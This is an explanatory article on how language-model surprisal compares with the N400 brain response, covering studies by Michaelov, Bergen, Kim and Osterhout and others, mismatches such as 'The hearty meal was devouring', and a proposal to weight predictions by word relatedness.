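# What Mismatches Between Language-Model Predictions and Human Brain Responses Reveal About Meaning in Text-Trained Models

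## How predicted words are compared with brain responses

A language model is a computer system that learns from text to assign a probability to each possible next word. Human readers also form expectations as they read a sentence, and electrodes on the scalp can detect some of the effects. The best known is the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is smaller when the context has made the word's meaning easier to access. Since the early 2010s, researchers have compared models' word probabilities with the size of the N400. Over large collections of words, the N400 tends to be larger when the model gives the word a lower probability. This relationship doesn't hold in some kinds of sentence, and researchers disagree about what that implies for meaning in models trained only on text.

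One such sentence begins "The hearty meal was devouring". Kim and Osterhout (2005), in *The independence of combinatory semantic processing*, showed it to readers one word at a time and found no reliable difference between the N400 to "devouring" and the N400 to "devoured" in the ordinary version, "The hearty meal was devoured". The readers did notice the oddity, since they accepted such sentences only 2% of the time. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, ran the same materials through versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, open models from 2018 and 2019 that are far smaller than the strongest models of 2026. On average, each model gave verbs like "devouring" a much lower probability than verbs like "devoured". The models are right about English here, because "devouring" is a strange way to continue the sentence.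 This leaves open why the N400 hardly changes, and whether that counts against the model or against the N400 as a measure of expectation.

### From next-word prediction to surprisal

The simplest way to estimate a word's probability is to count. The probability of "sugar" after "cream and" is the number of times "cream and sugar" occurs in a large body of text divided by the number of times "cream and" occurs. In *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) point out that this method fails when a plausible phrase is missing from the text. If "feed my iguana" never occurs, "iguana" gets a probability of zero after "feed my", even if "feed my snake" does occur.

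Modern models are neural networks, and they avoid the problem by representing each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The network passes the embeddings of the words in a text through layers of adjustable weights and outputs a probability for every item in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After enough text, "iguana" and "snake" have similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts, without anyone having to label them as animals or pets. The model can then give "iguana" a fair probability after "feed my" even if the phrase never occurred in training. Linguists call the idea behind this the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. It is the main reason for thinking that a model trained only on text could learn anything about meaning.

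Researchers usually convert the probability into surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

With a logarithm of base 2 the unit is the bit. A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, because 8 is 2 multiplied by itself three times, and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of 0. Each extra bit halves the probability, so the gap of 7 bits between these two words means that one is 128 times less likely than the other. Many models split words into pieces, in which case the surprisals of the pieces add up: if "devour" has probability 1/64 and "ing" has probability 1/16 after it, the whole word comes to 6 + 4 = 10 bits. Lee and colleagues measured what they call the surprisal effect in the same currency, by subtracting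 the surprisal of the verb in the plausible sentence from that in the implausible one. (BERT and RoBERTa fill in a missing word from the words on both sides of it. GPT-2 works from left to right, which makes it the closer parallel to a reader.)

Surprisal depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that appeared. A word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits whether the model put nearly all the remaining probability on one other word or spread it over thousands. This matters when comparing surprisal with the N400.

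### The N400, the P600 and cloze probability

An event-related potential, or ERP, is the average electrical response at the scalp, time-locked to an event such as the appearance of a word. Single recordings are noisy, but averaging over many trials removes most of the activity unrelated to the word, leaving a wave with a few characteristic bumps. The method tracks rapid changes in brain activity but locates that activity only roughly. In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) say that around 10 million neurons must be active together before a signal reaches the scalp.

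The "N" in N400 stands for negative, and a larger N400 is a more negative one. Kutas and Hillyard (1980), in *Reading Senseless Sentences*, discovered it by having people read seven-word sentences at one word per second. In two of their experiments, a quarter of the sentences ended in a word that was grammatical but did not fit, as in "He spread the warm bread with socks". These endings produced a negative wave, although earlier work had led them to expect the positive wave that surprising stimuli usually produce. The negative wave was larger for strong misfits ("He took a sip from the transmitter") than for moderate ones ("He took a sip from the waterfall"). When the last word made sense but appeared in oversized letters, it produced a positive wave. This was early evidence that the N400 is narrower than a general response to surprise.

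A sentence does not have to be nonsensical to produce an N400. *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* describes a later finding by the same two researchers, that "dog" in "Don't touch the wet dog" produces a larger N400 than "paint" in "Don't touch the wet paint", although both sentences make sense. Ordinary predictable speech produces N400s too, as *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models* (2026) emphasizes in a study of people listening to an audiobook. Experimenters therefore nearly always report a difference in N400 size between two conditions, which they call an N400 effect.

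Kutas and Hillyard compared grammatical errors with errors of meaning in *Event-related brain potentials to grammatical errors and semantic anomalies*, and only the words with the wrong meaning produced a large N400. The response to grammatical errors was weaker, less consistent, and spread differently over the scalp. Later researchers tied many such errors to another component, the P600, a positive-going wave that starts about 600 milliseconds after the word. The verb in "The spoiled child throw the toys", an example from *Is There a Processing Preference for Object Relative Clauses in Chinese?*, typically triggers it. Some implausible words also produce a P600, and the "devouring" sentences produced a strong one.

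Before language models were good enough, researchers usually measured how expected a word was by its cloze probability, the share of people who supply that word when asked to complete the sentence. If 90 out of 100 people finish "I take my coffee with cream and" with "sugar", its cloze probability is 0.9. Words with a higher cloze probability produce a smaller N400, and Michaelov and colleagues cite correlations between the two of 0.9 or more in magnitude. However, cloze probability can't reliably distinguish very unlikely words from one another. With 100 respondents, a word that one reader in a thousand might offer will most likely score zero, and so will a nonsensical ending such as "socks". A language model gives each of them its own small probability, which is much of its appeal to experimenters.

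A word with no context produces a large N400. Supportive context reduces it, but a broken expectation does not increase it. Michaelov and Bergen (2020), in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, therefore warn against treating the N400 as a measure of how badly a prediction has failed. The evidence includes sentence pairs of the kind that Michaelov and colleagues describe. In "The bill was due at the end of the hour", most readers strongly expect "month" instead of "hour". In "He kicked himself when he realized that he forgot the key", they have no strong expectation for the last word. Yet "hour" and "key" produce N400s of similar size. Surprisal likewise depends only on the probability the model gave the word that appeared, regardless of how it distributed the rest. Michaelov and Bergen give this as a reason why surprisal tracks the N400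 better than measures computed over the whole range of predicted words. Researchers still disagree about whether supportive context activates a predicted word or only related meanings.

### Comparing conditions, single trials and internal states

The most direct comparison starts from a published ERP experiment. The researcher feeds its sentences to a language model, collects the surprisal of each critical word, and checks whether the conditions that differed in the N400 also differ in surprisal, and in the same direction. Michaelov and Bergen did this for eleven experiments with two recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes a sentence word by word. The original experimenters built their conditions to differ in only one respect, so a mismatch can be tied to that difference. But the approach relies on statistical significance, and noisy recordings from 24 readers can miss a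 real difference, whereas a model gives the same surprisal every time. The N400 is also measured in microvolts and surprisal in bits, so the comparison gives an ordering of conditions but reveals little about the size of the differences.

Regression deals with size better. The researcher takes the voltage for each word and each reader, rather than averaging within conditions, and tests whether surprisal helps to predict it after accounting for other known influences. Frank, Otten and colleagues (2013), in *Word surprisal predicts N400 amplitude during reading*, recorded 24 people reading 205 sentences from unpublished novels, which gave 32,010 usable measurements. They first entered each word's frequency, length and position, along with the voltage just before it appeared. Adding surprisal then improved the prediction of the N400, but not of any of the three other components they examined.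 They left out the P600 because the next word could appear only 600 milliseconds after the last. The overall improvement concealed a difference between types of word. It came almost entirely from content words such as nouns and verbs. For function words such as "the" and "of", which made up close to half the data, surprisal had no significant effect on the N400.

The same technique can test whether surprisal is enough. Trott and colleagues recommend fitting two equations, one that predicts the human response from surprisal alone and one that also includes the experimental condition:

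- reduced: response ~ surprisal
- full: response ~ surprisal + condition

If an equation with both surprisal and the experimental condition fits the brain responses no better than one with surprisal alone, surprisal accounts for everything the condition could explain. If it fits better, the condition carries information missing from the model's probabilities, though surprisal may still account for part of the effect. This test is stricter than checking whether the model's probabilities differ between conditions, which they very often do.

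An encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a language model's internal states rather than from its word probabilities. These states are lists of numbers that the network computes before it makes a prediction. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 such numbers at each layer for each piece of text. Researchers find the weighted sum of these numbers that best matches the brain recordings for part of the material, then test how well the same weights predict the recordings for the rest. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) cites work in which the states of the largest GPT-2 predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a frontal brain region long known to be involved in language. A successful prediction means that the states contain information that correlates with the brain's response, but not that the network uses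 this information to predict the next word. An encoding model can therefore succeed on sentences where surprisal fails without the two results contradicting each other.

### Over-prediction and under-prediction

A small invented data set shows how a relation can be strong overall but fail on particular sentences. Each row compares the responses to the last words of two sentences.

| Sentence pair | Surprisal (bits) | Size of N400 (microvolts) |
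|---|---|---|
| The tea needs sugar / gravel | 2 / 14 | 1.0 / 6.5 |
| She posted the letter / lamp | 3 / 12 | 1.5 / 5.5 |
| He parked the car / sofa | 2 / 13 | 1.0 / 6.0 |
| The cake was eaten / eating | 4 / 12 | 2.0 / 2.2 |
| Most owls hunt mice / Few owls hunt mice | 5 / 5 | 2.0 / 3.5 |

Over the ten sentences, the correlation between surprisal and the N400 is 0.86, and the best-fitting straight line adds about 0.37 microvolts for each bit of surprisal. The fit is close overall but poor for some comparisons. For the cake sentences, the line predicts a difference of about 3 microvolts, but the invented readers show a difference of 0.2. This is called over-prediction, where surprisal differs between two conditions but the brain response does not, or differs relatively less. The owl sentences show under-prediction, where the brain response differs between two conditions but surprisal does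 not, or differs relatively less. "Mice" is equally probable after "most" and "few" in this example, yet the N400 is larger after "few". Neither term implies that the error lies in the model.

The word "relatively" matters because a pair can show over-prediction even when both measures move in the same direction. Suppose the N400 to "eating" had been 3.0 microvolts. Both measures would then have moved in the same direction, and a significance test might have counted the pair as a success. But it would still be over-prediction, because 8 bits would go with only 1 microvolt, while 9 bits go with 4 microvolts in the letter pair. This judgement depends on how bits translate into microvolts, and the relationship is probably not linear. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* reports that surprisal raised to the power 0.6 captured everything that surprisal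 and raw probability explained in 27 of 30 combinations of language model and data set. On that curve, the step from 3 to 10 bits corresponds to about 2.0 units of amplitude, and the step from 10 to 17 bits to about 1.5. Some shrinkage in amplitude differences among very improbable words is therefore expected and should not be counted as a mismatch. The curve would not explain the mismatch in the cake pair, which covers nearly the same range of surprisal as the letter pair.

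### What "semantic representation" can mean

Whether a mismatch shows that a model lacks semantic representations (internal states that carry meaning) depends on the kind of meaning. Researchers use "semantic representations" in at least three senses.

The most modest kind of meaning is word relatedness. "Devour" is related to "meal" but not to "tabletop", whatever sentence the words appear in. Embeddings capture this fairly directly. Michaelov and colleagues measured it as the cosine similarity between the embedding of a final word and the average embedding of the words before it. Such an average ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "the customer that the waitress served" from "the waitress that the customer served", an example from Lee and colleagues. Telling those phrases apart requires composed sentence meaning, a representation of who did what to whom that depends on how the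 words fit together. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (2026) compares models with brain recordings and finds that the models capture this kind of meaning poorly.

Brain responses can distinguish between two kinds of implausibility that a low probability does not. *The Relation between Thematic Role Computing and Semantic Relatedness Processing* describes an experiment by Gina Kuperberg and colleagues in which people read that at breakfast the boys would "plant" something. The sentence is grammatical and boys can plant things, but planting doesn't fit what people know about breakfast, and the verb produced a clear N400 effect. When people read that the eggs "would eat", the response was mainly a P600.

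Language models can also be tested on world knowledge by itself. In "When the rock fell on the vase, it broke", readers take "it" to be the vase. Trott and colleagues describe an experiment that tested GPT-3, a model from 2020, on sentences like this. Its probabilities partly predicted which object people chose, but separate plausibility ratings for each reading predicted the choices much better. GPT-3's probabilities therefore under-predicted a human judgement that depends on knowing what falling rocks do. This result doesn't show whether the model relates words well or keeps track of which noun is the subject. The "few" and "most" sentences also test composed meaning and hardly test relatedness, because both use the same nouns and verbs. The "devouring" case is harder to classify. "Meal" and "devour" are closely related, which may keep the N400 small, while the model's high surprisal shows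 that it is sensitive to the form of the verb. This mismatch is not good evidence that the model knows less about the sentence than the reader does.

Researchers have drawn three broad conclusions from such mismatches. Some hold that prediction from text is enough to explain the N400. Michaelov and colleagues argue this after finding that GPT-3's surprisal accounts for the effects of expectancy, plausibility and relatedness in their data. Others hold that an adequate model also needs representations of events, roles or the world. *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* accordingly tests a language model's surprisal alongside the changes in a second network that represents the meaning of the whole sentence. Still others hold that the N400 is the wrong measure of expectation because it reflects how easily a reader retrieves a word's meaning from memory, and a reader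 may easily retrieve the meaning of "devouring" after "meal" without having expected the word in that form.

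## Where predictions and the N400 disagreed across eleven experiments

Michaelov and Bergen took the sentences from eleven published ERP experiments, reported in six papers, and tested whether surprisal differed wherever the N400 did. Such comparisons can show which properties of a sentence affect both measures, which their overall correlation does not. The researchers wanted to know how much of the N400 a reader's experience of language alone could explain. Most earlier neural-network models of the N400 could not be used to test this, because their builders had given them information about meaning, either as input or as the output to learn.

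Michaelov and Bergen used two recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the sentence from one word to the next. They chose this design partly because such networks, like people, process words in order and retain less information about distant ones. The smaller network, GRNN (2018), was trained on 90 million tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and had a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The larger, JRNN (2016), was trained on 1 billion tokens and had a vocabulary of nearly 800,000. Both are far weaker than the models of 2026.

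Michaelov and Bergen counted a difference between conditions as significant when its p-value was below 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least that large if the conditions did not really differ.)

### Where surprisal followed the N400

The networks' predictions agreed with the N400 in most of the comparisons. Readers had a smaller N400 to the typical noun in "prosecutors accuse defendants" than to the odd one in "prosecutors accuse sheriffs", and both networks gave "defendants" the lower surprisal. Both also gave "sank" a lower surprisal than "coughed" in "The boat sailed down the river and sank/coughed", which again matched the N400.

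The networks also reproduced a subtler effect of relatedness. After "The student is going to the library to borrow a", the expected word "book" produced the smallest N400. "Page" makes little sense there, yet it produced a smaller N400 than "sofa", apparently because pages are related to books. "Hook", which only looks like "book", did not. Surprisal had the same pattern in both networks. In an older experiment with plausible endings, such as "The pizza was too hot to chew", the larger network's surprisal differed between words related to the best ending and unrelated words (p < 0.001), but GRNN's did not differ significantly (p = 0.820).

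All but one of the failures were over-predictions. The exception was an under-prediction, in which "few" and "rarely" changed readers' N400 to typical nouns without a matching change in surprisal.

### Where the networks reacted more than readers

The over-predictions came from three papers. In the table, "larger" and "higher" describe the response to the first sentence's last word relative to the second's.

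| First sentence | Second sentence | N400 | GRNN surprisal | JRNN surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The murder had been witnessing | The murder had been witnessed | no significant difference | higher, p < 0.001 | higher, p < 0.001 |
| The murder had been witnessing | The bystanders had been witnessing | no significant difference | higher, p < 0.001 | higher, p < 0.001 |
| The unpleasant cough syrup was witnessing | The murder had been witnessing | larger, p < 0.05 | higher, p < 0.001 | higher, p < 0.001 |
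| The chef entrusted the recipe carrots | The chef entrusted the recipe to carrots | no significant difference | higher, p < 0.001 | higher, p < 0.001 |
| The chef entrusted the recipe relatives | The chef entrusted the recipe to relatives | accounts differ | higher, p < 0.001 | higher, p < 0.001 |
| The chef entrusted the recipe relatives | The chef entrusted the recipe to carrots | no significant difference | no significant difference, p = 0.274 | no significant difference, p = 0.056 |
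| The chef entrusted the recipe carrots | The chef entrusted the recipe relatives | not reported | no significant difference, p = 0.059 | different, p < 0.001 |
| The aunt heard that he | The aunt heard that she | no significant difference | higher, p < 0.001 | higher, p < 0.001 |

The "murder" sentences belong to the same set as "The hearty meal was devouring". Kim and Osterhout wrote 96 of these, each with two normal counterparts, one with the verb corrected ("witnessed") and one with a subject that could do the witnessing ("the bystanders"). In a second experiment, with 29 new readers, they shuffled the subjects so that verbs followed unrelated inanimate nouns, as in "The dusty tabletops were devouring". These verbs produced a larger N400 than either "devoured" or "devouring" after "meal". The shuffled sentences paired the same nouns and verbs differently, so the small N400 to "The hearty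 meal was devouring" must depend on the connection between "meal" and "devour".

Both networks captured part of this pattern by assigning the highest surprisal to the unrelated pairs. They failed on the related pairs, where surprisal was higher than in either normal version but the N400 was not reliably larger. The networks' predictions depended on how the subject and the ending fit together, not just on the "-ing" ending, since "witnessing" had a lower surprisal after "the bystanders" than after "the murder".

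The human data in this mismatch show no significant N400 difference, and the first experiment had only 24 readers. A comparison within 24 people has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much the difference varies from reader to reader. Kim and Osterhout's test statistic implies an observed difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between the anomalous verbs and "witnessed", in the direction that surprisal predicts. If the true difference were that size, fewer than a third of such experiments would yield a significant result. In a footnote, they report that the N400 was slightly larger to the anomalous verbs and that the difference came closest to significance between 450 and 500 milliseconds (p = 0.07). In the second experiment, the corresponding difference was much weaker (p > 0.4).

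The P600 may also have hidden some of the N400. Kim and Osterhout measured the N400 by averaging the voltage from 400 to 600 milliseconds, but in the first experiment the positive wave began at about 550, inside that window. *Neural correlates of processing syntactic, semantic, and thematic relationships in sentences*, by Kuperberg, Caplan and colleagues, found a small N400 effect and a robust P600 when a verb cast an inanimate noun as the doer. *The role of syntactic and semantic cues in preventing temporary illusions*, by Stone and Rabovsky (2025), tested 74 German speakers on reversed roles like those in "the cop that the thief arrested", where the N400 is sometimes small. Readers could avoid the illusion that such sentences are plausible if neutral material delayed the verb. The N400 effect in the "murder" sentences is therefore more likely to be small than absent. A small effect could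 still be an over-prediction in the relative sense, but establishing that requires the size of the surprisal difference, and Michaelov and Bergen report only its direction and significance.

### A missing "to"

The recipe sentences separate grammar from meaning more cleanly. Ainsworth-Darnell, Shulman and Boland (1998), in *Dissociating Brain Responses to Syntactic and Semantic Anomalies*, started with normal sentences such as "The chef entrusted the recipe to relatives before he left Italy". Omitting "to" creates a grammatical error, replacing "relatives" with "carrots" creates an error of meaning, and doing both creates a double error. Michaelov and Bergen compared "carrots" with and without "to" before it. Omitting "to" raised surprisal in both networks but did not significantly change the N400. They took this as a sign that the grammatical error affected surprisal relatively more than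 the N400.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. *Discriminating Between Syntactic and Semantic Processing*, a working paper on the same experiment, reports that 32 students each read 40 critical sentences, only ten per condition. The N400 may also have been near its maximum already, with little room to increase, since the context gives "carrots" almost no support even when "to" is present. By contrast, *Semantic Processing Persists despite Anomalous Syntactic Category* reports that combining the two kinds of error in Chinese passive sentences produced a larger N400 than either error alone. The grammatical error there was of a different type, a noun where readers expected a verb.

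"Relatives" may provide better evidence, but accounts of how readers responded to it conflict. According to Michaelov and Bergen, all three kinds of error produced a larger N400 than the normal sentence. The working paper reports a reliable increase only for the two conditions with "carrots", and for "relatives" without "to" it reports a P600 instead. The abstract of the published article likewise links grammatical errors to the P600 and errors of meaning to the N400. Li and Futrell (2024), who ran the same sentences through GPT-2 in *Decomposition of surprisal*, summarize the human result the same way.

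If this second account is right, the case for over-prediction is stronger. It would mean that leaving out "to" before "relatives" had no reliable effect on the N400, even though it raised surprisal to a level not significantly different from that of "to carrots" in either network. Readers had good reason to treat the two errors differently, because "relatives" fit the intended meaning and only the grammar was wrong. Ainsworth-Darnell gave questionnaires to a separate group, who understood the sentences without "to" as intended.

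The original researchers never reported a test of "relatives" against "carrots" when both lacked "to". Michaelov and Bergen acknowledge this gap. Judging from the published graphs, they say the N400 was smaller for "relatives" than for "to carrots", and that a significant difference between "relatives" and "carrots" without "to" is possible. JRNN distinguished these last two conditions and GRNN narrowly missed doing so, but neither result counts as a match or a mismatch without the human test.

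### A pronoun that does not match

The third case comes from a 1995 experiment by Lee Osterhout and Linda Mobley. "The aunt heard that he had won the lottery" is ungrammatical if "he" refers to the aunt, but fine if "he" refers to a man not yet mentioned. The N400 did not differ significantly between "he" and "she", but both networks gave "she" a lower surprisal. According to *Neural correlates of semantic and syntactic processes*, "he" produced a larger P600, but only when readers judged the sentence unacceptable.

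The networks' preference makes sense as prediction, because a writer who has just mentioned an aunt is more likely to continue with "she", even though "he" breaks no rule. In later studies, readers also registered the mismatch. *Who's he?* reports a sustained negative wave over the front of the head after mismatching pronouns in all three of its experiments, which used nearly identical sentences. In two of them, the wave was robust only in people with higher reading spans, a measure of working memory for sentences. *Distinct ERP signatures for singular "they" and gender violations* describes this wave, the Nref, as beginning at about the same time as the N400 and associates it with difficulty linking a pronoun to a particular person. The 1995 null result therefore applies to only one component of the brain's response, and people may still notice the mismatch within half a second.

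Pronouns are also function words, and Frank and colleagues found no significant relation between surprisal and the N400 for function words. The mismatch here may have more to do with the N400's weak response to the predictability of words like "he" than with aunts and gender.

Osterhout and Mobley also measured the N400 at the end of the sentence. It was larger after a mismatching pronoun, but only for readers who considered the sentence ungrammatical. In the networks, a mismatching pronoun did not significantly change the surprisal of the last word (GRNN p = 0.775, JRNN p = 0.112). This result matches only the readers who did not consider the sentence ungrammatical, so Michaelov and Bergen left the comparison out of their conclusions.

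### The proposal to add relatedness

Michaelov and Bergen concluded that exposure to language alone cannot entirely explain the activation of meaning that the N400 reflects. The mismatches seemed to require opposite remedies. A model might need a more explicit representation of quantity to capture the effect of "few". For "The murder had been witnessing", they suggested a "shallower or broader" representation that would leave out the verb's ending and the roles in the event. Their example was spreading activation, in which thinking of one concept partly activates others connected to it in memory, so "murder" would make "witness" easier to access in any grammatical form.

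Michaelov and Bergen also sketched a way to put this into a language model, but did not build or test it. The model would add up the embeddings of the words so far into a single context vector and measure how similar each possible next word is to that vector. It would then weight each word's probability by this similarity before converting the probability to surprisal. The context vector came from work by Stefan Frank and Roel Willems, who had used a word's distance from such a vector to predict activity in brain regions linked to the N400.

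One simple version of the idea multiplies each probability by a positive weight, s(w), that grows with similarity:

P′(w) = P(w) × s(w) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the new surprisal:

surprisal′(w) = surprisal(w) − log₂ s(w) + log₂ Z

This version would fail to remove the over-prediction. "Devoured" and "devouring" are about equally related to "meal", so they would receive about the same weight, and the difference between their surprisals would stay the same. Only the difference between related and unrelated verbs would grow, which would make the over-prediction smaller relative to the effect of an unrelated verb.

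The two sources of information can instead be mixed, for example by taking 90% of the new probability from the network and 10% from relatedness alone, regardless of grammar. The invented numbers below show surprisal in bits after "The hearty meal was". In the multiplied version, related words become four times as probable and unrelated words a quarter as probable. In the mixed version, relatedness alone gives each form of "devour" a probability of 1/128 and "wiping" a probability of 1/16,384.

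| Next word | Network alone | Multiplied by relatedness | Mixed with relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| devoured | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| devouring | 14.0 | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| wiping | 14.0 | 16.0 | 14.0 |

Mixing roughly halves the gap between "devoured" and "devouring" and leaves "wiping" as surprising as before. This is closer to the human pattern. Neither version does much to reduce the mismatch on pronouns. Embeddings learned from text tend to place "aunt" closer to "she" than to "he", so correcting for relatedness could make that mismatch worse.

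The proposal also fits awkwardly with the conclusion that text is not enough, because the embeddings it relies on come from text. If adding them removed the mismatches, then text would already contain the information needed to explain the N400, and the problem would be using next-word probability as the only summary of it. The over-predictions are compatible with this. In each of them, the networks distinguished two sentences that the N400 did not, which does not look like a lack of information about either sentence. The "few" and "rarely" results are better evidence that something is missing, at least from these two networks. The argument for a separate associative process has also weakened somewhat since 2020. Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, found that eight newer models nearly always favoured nonsensical words related to the context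 over unrelated ones, which suggests that prediction can produce such effects on its own.

### What two networks can stand for

The two networks sometimes disagreed. GRNN missed the relatedness effect in the pizza sentences, but JRNN, a larger network trained on about eleven times as much text, captured it. If Michaelov and Bergen had tested only GRNN, its failure would have looked like another limit of learning from text. A failure in both networks is stronger evidence of such a limit, but the two share a basic design, and that design could be the cause instead.

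Lee and colleagues also found the over-prediction for "devouring" in newer models (GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa), so it isn't limited to recurrent networks. But the size of the reaction to grammatical errors seems to vary between models. *A unified information-theoretic model of EEG signatures of human language processing* (2022), which used RoBERTa on other materials, reports that grammatical errors raised surprisal less than errors of meaning did. In GRNN and JRNN, surprisal had not differed significantly between the missing "to" and the word "carrots".

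Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, argue more generally against treating the probabilities of different models as interchangeable. They compared three small open models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and Pythia-160M, on about 52,000 words that people had supplied to complete 3,085 sentences. GPT-2 and Pythia gave very similar probabilities at their final layers, with a correlation of 0.92, but the probability of a likely word rose gradually through Pythia's layers and jumped near the end in GPT-2. The models' probabilities agreed much less with people's responses, with a correlation of 0.45 for the best model, and agreement was worst for improbable words. This may be partly because people rarely supply such words. But "carrots" and "witnessing" are improbable too, and a model's estimates for such words have the least human data to support them.

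Changing the model can even reverse the direction of a mismatch. Michaelov and Bergen described the "murder" sentences as violations of event structure and found that the recurrent networks' surprisal was too sensitive to them. Li and Futrell tested GPT-2 on another such violation, in sentences like "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served", where the customer and the waitress have swapped roles. People asked to complete the sentences were far less likely to supply the verb after the swap, but GPT-2's surprisal rose too little. "Served" has the same form whoever does the serving, whereas "witnessing" after "the murder" has an ending that clashes with its subject. The recurrent networks' strong reaction may therefore depend on that visible clash, and is poor evidence that they were more sensitive than readers to who does what in an event.

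## The view that word prediction from text explains the N400

In 2020, Michaelov and Bergen concluded that exposure to language alone could not fully explain the N400, but their evidence came from two recurrent networks. Four years later, Michaelov and colleagues argued nearly the opposite in *Strong Prediction*. They used GPT-3, which has 175 billion adjustable weights and learned from about 300 times as much text as the larger of the two networks. They proposed that the brain continually predicts upcoming words from the statistics of language, and that the N400 reflects whatever part of a word's meaning the prediction has not already activated. On this account, plausible words and words related to the context produce a smaller N400 only because they are easier to predict.

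Many researchers think the N400 also reflects a second process, in which the meanings of earlier words stay active briefly and make a later word with a similar meaning easier to process, even if it was not predictable. The two explanations are hard to separate because related words also tend to be predictable. To show that prediction alone explains the N400, researchers therefore need to show that relatedness has no further effect once they measure predictability well enough.

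### Four endings for each sentence

Michaelov and colleagues recorded 50 volunteers as they read sentences one word at a time. The analysis covered 125 sentence beginnings, each with four possible last words. At least 35 other people completed each beginning to provide the cloze probabilities, and at least 30 more rated the finished sentences from 1 (very plausible) to 5 (very implausible). The example words below all follow "It's hard to admit when one is", and the numbers are averages over all 125 beginnings.

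| Ending | Example | Cloze probability | Plausibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | wrong | 49.8% | 1.4 |
| Related to the best ending | incorrect | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| Unrelated to the best ending | lonely | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| Implausible | screened | 0% | 4.3 |

Comparing "incorrect" with "lonely" isolates relatedness, because both kinds of ending have the same average cloze probability and plausibility. Comparing "lonely" with "screened" mainly tests plausibility. As expected, the best endings produced the smallest N400 and the implausible ones the largest, with the unrelated endings in between. Related endings produced almost the same N400 as the best endings, although people had supplied the best endings about twenty times as often as the related ones.

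To measure relatedness, Michaelov and colleagues compared each last word with its averaged context in two sets of embeddings, GloVe and fastText, both learned from web text. They then tested how well each measure predicted the N400 on single trials. Every equation already included the word's frequency and the number of similarly spelled words. Adding GPT-3's surprisal improved the fit the most (χ² = 126.6, where higher means a bigger improvement), followed by plausibility ratings (114.5), fastText similarity (49.1), cloze probability (31.6) and GloVe similarity (30.6).

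The more important tests added one measure to an equation that already contained another. The p-values are corrected for the number of tests.

| Already in the equation | Added | Improvement (χ²) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze probability | GloVe similarity to context | 21.0 | < 0.001 |
| Cloze probability | fastText similarity to context | 31.6 | < 0.001 |
| GloVe similarity to context | GPT-3 surprisal | 96.3 | < 0.001 |
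| fastText similarity to context | GPT-3 surprisal | 77.8 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-3 surprisal | GloVe similarity to context | 0.4 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3 surprisal | fastText similarity to context | 0.4 | 1.000 |
| Cloze and GloVe similarity | Plausibility rating | 70.3 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-3 surprisal | Plausibility rating | 1.9 | 0.715 |
| GPT-3 surprisal | GloVe similarity to best ending | 4.0 | 0.192 |
| GPT-3 surprisal | fastText similarity to best ending | 4.3 | 0.175 |

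A researcher with only cloze probability would conclude from the first two rows that relatedness has its own effect. That effect disappears when the analysis includes GPT-3's surprisal. Cloze probability cannot explain why "incorrect" and "lonely" differ, because people supply such words equally often on average, and it gives every implausible ending a score of zero. Some of the earlier evidence for a second process may therefore have come from a poor measure of prediction.

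The last two rows, which test whether it matters how similar a word is to the best ending (as "incorrect" is to "wrong"), are less clear. Before the correction, both p-values were below 0.05 (0.044 and 0.039), and they fell to 0.025 and 0.017 when Michaelov and colleagues left out the best endings themselves. Correcting for many tests reduces false positives, but a strict correction also makes it easier to defend the claim that surprisal leaves nothing for relatedness to explain, because that claim depends on finding no effect. The mismatch comes from GPT-3 mildly over-predicting the difference between words like "incorrect" and "wrong". Readers' N400s to them were nearly the same, while GPT-3's surprisal differed more.

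Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that this result is equivocal, but point out that even a real effect would involve prediction. A word's relation to the best ending can make it easier to process only if the reader has already activated that ending or its meaning. That seems right, but it would also mean that readers predict something broader than the next word, and that next-word probability is an incomplete measure of what they predict.

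### What this means for the proposal to add relatedness

These results count against one version of the earlier proposal to weight a model's predictions by relatedness. Suppose the model multiplies each word's probability by 2 raised to the power k × similarity, where k sets how much relatedness matters. The new surprisal is then

surprisal′(w) = surprisal(w) − k × similarity(w) + log₂ Z

The last term is the same for every ending of a given sentence, and the regressions already included a separate baseline for each sentence beginning. Predicting the N400 from surprisal and similarity together therefore amounts to estimating k. An improvement of 0.4 gives no reason to think k differs from zero, so the extra weighting would be pointless for these sentences.

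The result doesn't rule out the version that mixes in some probability from relatedness alone, because that version does not reduce to such a regression. The sentences also didn't include errors like "The murder had been witnessing", which prompted the proposal. With GPT-3, the addition seems unnecessary for ordinary differences in relatedness, but it may still be needed where relatedness and grammar conflict.

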